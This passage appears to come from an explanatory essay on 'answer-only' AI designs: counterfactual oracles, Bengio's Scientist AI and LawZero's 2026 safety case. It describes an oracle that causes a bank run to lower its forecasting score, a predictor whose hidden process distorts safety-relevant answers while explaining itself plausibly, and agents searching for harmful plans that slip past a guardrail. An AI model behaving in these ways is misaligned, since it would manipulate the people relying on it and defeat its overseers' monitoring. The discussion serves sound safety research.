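Honesty therefore doesn't determine which forecast the oracle gives, but the way its developers score it might. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and an accurate forecast of $p$ scores $p(1-p)$ on average. The calm forecast scores 0.0475 and the alarming one 0.0099. An oracle that learned to minimise this score would cause the bank run, even with no hostility to banks, because a bank that is almost certain to fail is easier to predict.

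Other forecasts become wrong because people act on them. Suppose drivers avoid the ring road when an oracle gives a traffic jam there a probability of 50% or more, and the chance of a jam is then 10%. If the oracle gives a lower probability, they all take the road and the chance is 90%. Whatever probability the oracle gives, it will be inaccurate once drivers have read it.

Stuart Armstrong proposed a remedy called a counterfactual oracle. After the oracle writes an answer, a random device decides whether to hide it from everyone. Developers score the answer only if it was hidden, by comparing it with what happened later. If people read the answer, the oracle earns a fixed reward, so it has nothing to gain by influencing them.

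With the bank, the oracle would forecast 5%, since depositors who see no forecast stay calm. (This assumes they would behave as they do after reading a low one.) With the ring road, it would forecast what drivers do without a forecast, which may be useless to someone choosing a route today. The method also needs answers that people can check afterwards. It is slow, because if the device hides one answer in 100, developers have to ask about 100 questions to get one score. It works badly for plans, because people usually find out whether a plan would succeed by reading it and trying it.

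### Bengio's Scientist AI

The most developed proposal for a powerful system that only answers is the Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that an agent needs intelligence, goals and affordances, meaning the ability to act in the world. For them, a system has a goal if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. They want to keep the intelligence, remove the goals and restrict the system's actions to stating probabilities.

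The Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes what, and weights them by how well they explain the data and how short they are. An inference machine takes a question $X$ and a possible answer $Y$, and estimates the probability of $Y$ by averaging over the theories:

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(Y \mid X, T), \qquad P(T \mid D) \propto 2^{-\ell(T)}\,P(D \mid T).$$

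Here $D$ is the data, $T$ is a theory and $\ell(T)$ is its length in bits. Suppose two theories explain all the data on a new drug equally well, and one is three bits shorter, which gives it eight times the weight. The shorter theory puts the chance of serious harm at 1%, and the longer one puts it at 50%. The average is

$$\tfrac{8}{9} \times 1\% + \tfrac{1}{9} \times 50\% \approx 6.4\%.$$

A system that used only the single best theory would report 1% and might approve a drug that a more cautious system would stop. Adding up all possible theories is impossible in practice, so a neural network would have to approximate the result. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tried these methods only on short theories in particular fields and have not yet shown that they work at a large scale.

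Several features are meant to keep the system from developing goals. Training uses a fixed set of data and a target with a single correct answer, so nothing the system causes in the world can improve its score. The system keeps no memory between questions. It learns to distinguish "someone wrote that X" from "X is true", so that it can explain people's lies and ambitions without copying them. Like Armstrong's oracle, it can also answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on the world, which would deal with the bank run.

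Bengio and colleagues expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because its answers would get closer to the one correct probability. They propose using it to help scientists form hypotheses and design experiments, to help researchers work out how to build smarter systems safely, and as a guardrail on agents. The guardrail would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if that chance is too high.

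### The 2026 safety case

Bengio now leads research at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that is developing the idea. In July 2026 it released *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which gives a mathematical argument for the design. The central requirement is "consequence-invariant" training, in which developers never reward, rank or select a version of the predictor because of what its answers caused. This rules out choosing between saved versions by their accuracy after release, since that would favour versions that made the world easier to predict.

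An accidental danger remains, because training might happen to produce a harmful predictor. The safety case limits the probability of this:

$$\Pr(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R.$$

To find $R$, the researchers imagine sorting all possible predictors, before any training, into bands by how far they are from the ideal answers. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If $R$ were one in a trillion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

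The argument that $R$ is tiny applies only to harms that take many coordinated errors. Suppose a disaster requires the predictor to call 20 dangerous actions safe, and a randomly flawed predictor makes each mistake with probability 0.1. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of all 20 is $10^{-20}$. If a single misunderstanding would cause all of them, the chance is 0.1. So the result depends heavily on how errors are related. The researchers give reasons to think that training would not concentrate on the dangerous cases, and they include accidental concentration in $C$, but they argue for the size of these numbers without measuring them, and establishing their size is harder than proving the inequality.

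The safety case also proposes a way to handle answers that change what they describe. The predictor estimates what would follow from releasing each possible answer, and a separate program chooses among the accurate ones. For the bank, the program could choose the 5% forecast because it is safer. For the ring road, where no accurate forecast exists, it could publish the least inaccurate one, 50%, which would be wrong by 40 percentage points. Agents also choose answers for their effects, but this program would do so by rules that people can inspect.

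The same program can withhold an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set limit, compared with giving no answer. The log-odds of a probability $h$ are $\ln\frac{h}{1-h}$. With a limit of 1, the program would release an answer that raised the risk from 1% to 2%, an increase of 0.70 in log-odds, and withhold one that raised it from 1% to 3%, an increase of 1.12.

LawZero's announcement of the safety case, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. The case covers only the danger that the predictor develops hidden goals. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. The paper also specifies what labelling text as claims or facts must achieve, but doesn't give a finished method for doing it.

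### Predicting agents without becoming one

A system that predicts the world well has to predict people, companies and other AI systems, all of which pursue goals. It must therefore contain something that works out what a schemer would do next, and critics worry that this part could come to control the answers. Bengio and colleagues reply that forecasting a deception is different from deceiving. In their design, a statement of someone's goal is evidence about that person, and training doesn't push the predictor to adopt that goal. Bensinger's comparison with clouds supports them, since a system can model schemers without being one.

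They concede that a network could contain knowledge it cannot express in words, and that a hidden process might use this knowledge to distort the answers that matter for safety while giving sensible explanations elsewhere. They argue that such a process would either show up in the explanations the system has to give for its answers or require a coordinated pattern of errors, which training penalises. But if only a few of the many training questions are about safety, errors on them would barely affect the average. The safety case would then depend on such patterns being rare, which is the assumption that most needs testing.

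*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online critique, raises a related doubt about whether an AI that cannot model itself can still predict the world. Once many people rely on the predictor, its answers affect what happens. The 2026 design partly addresses this by letting the predictor forecast the effects of its own answers. Those forecasts give it some of the knowledge a manipulative system would need, so its safety depends more on how developers train it.

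### Asking the same system again and again

Someone could also deliberately turn the predictor into an agent, using a scaffold that repeatedly queries it for what a skilled agent would do next to reach some goal and carries out the answers. Bengio and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They also accept that asking the system for plans could bring back the dangers of agents, because searching for plans that are likely to succeed may closely resemble searching for reward.

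The safety of an answer depends partly on the type of question. The correct answer to whether a bridge will hold does not depend on what the person asking wants, but a request for the best way to get rich requires the system to select for an outcome. An honest predictor can answer the second question accurately and still give a ruthless plan, as the model in Veedrac's story did.

They reply that a second copy of the Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail, checking each question and answer and blocking those with too high a risk of harm. They add that technology alone cannot solve the problem and call for laws and international treaties. A person who controls both the predictor and the surrounding program could remove the guardrail. The 2026 safety case leaves such agents outside its scope, although LawZero describes agentic extensions as part of its current research.

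If the guardrail stays in place, it could do much better than human inspectors. In the earlier example, only one plan in 1,000 was harmless and inspectors mistakenly approved 1% of harmful plans, so an approved plan had a 9% chance of being harmless. If a guardrail mistakenly approved only one harmful plan in 100,000, that chance would rise to 99%. But this holds only if the harmful plans haven't been selected for their ability to pass the guardrail. An agent that can try many plans until one passes will tend to find the harmful ones that the guardrail mistakenly approves, which is why Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks.
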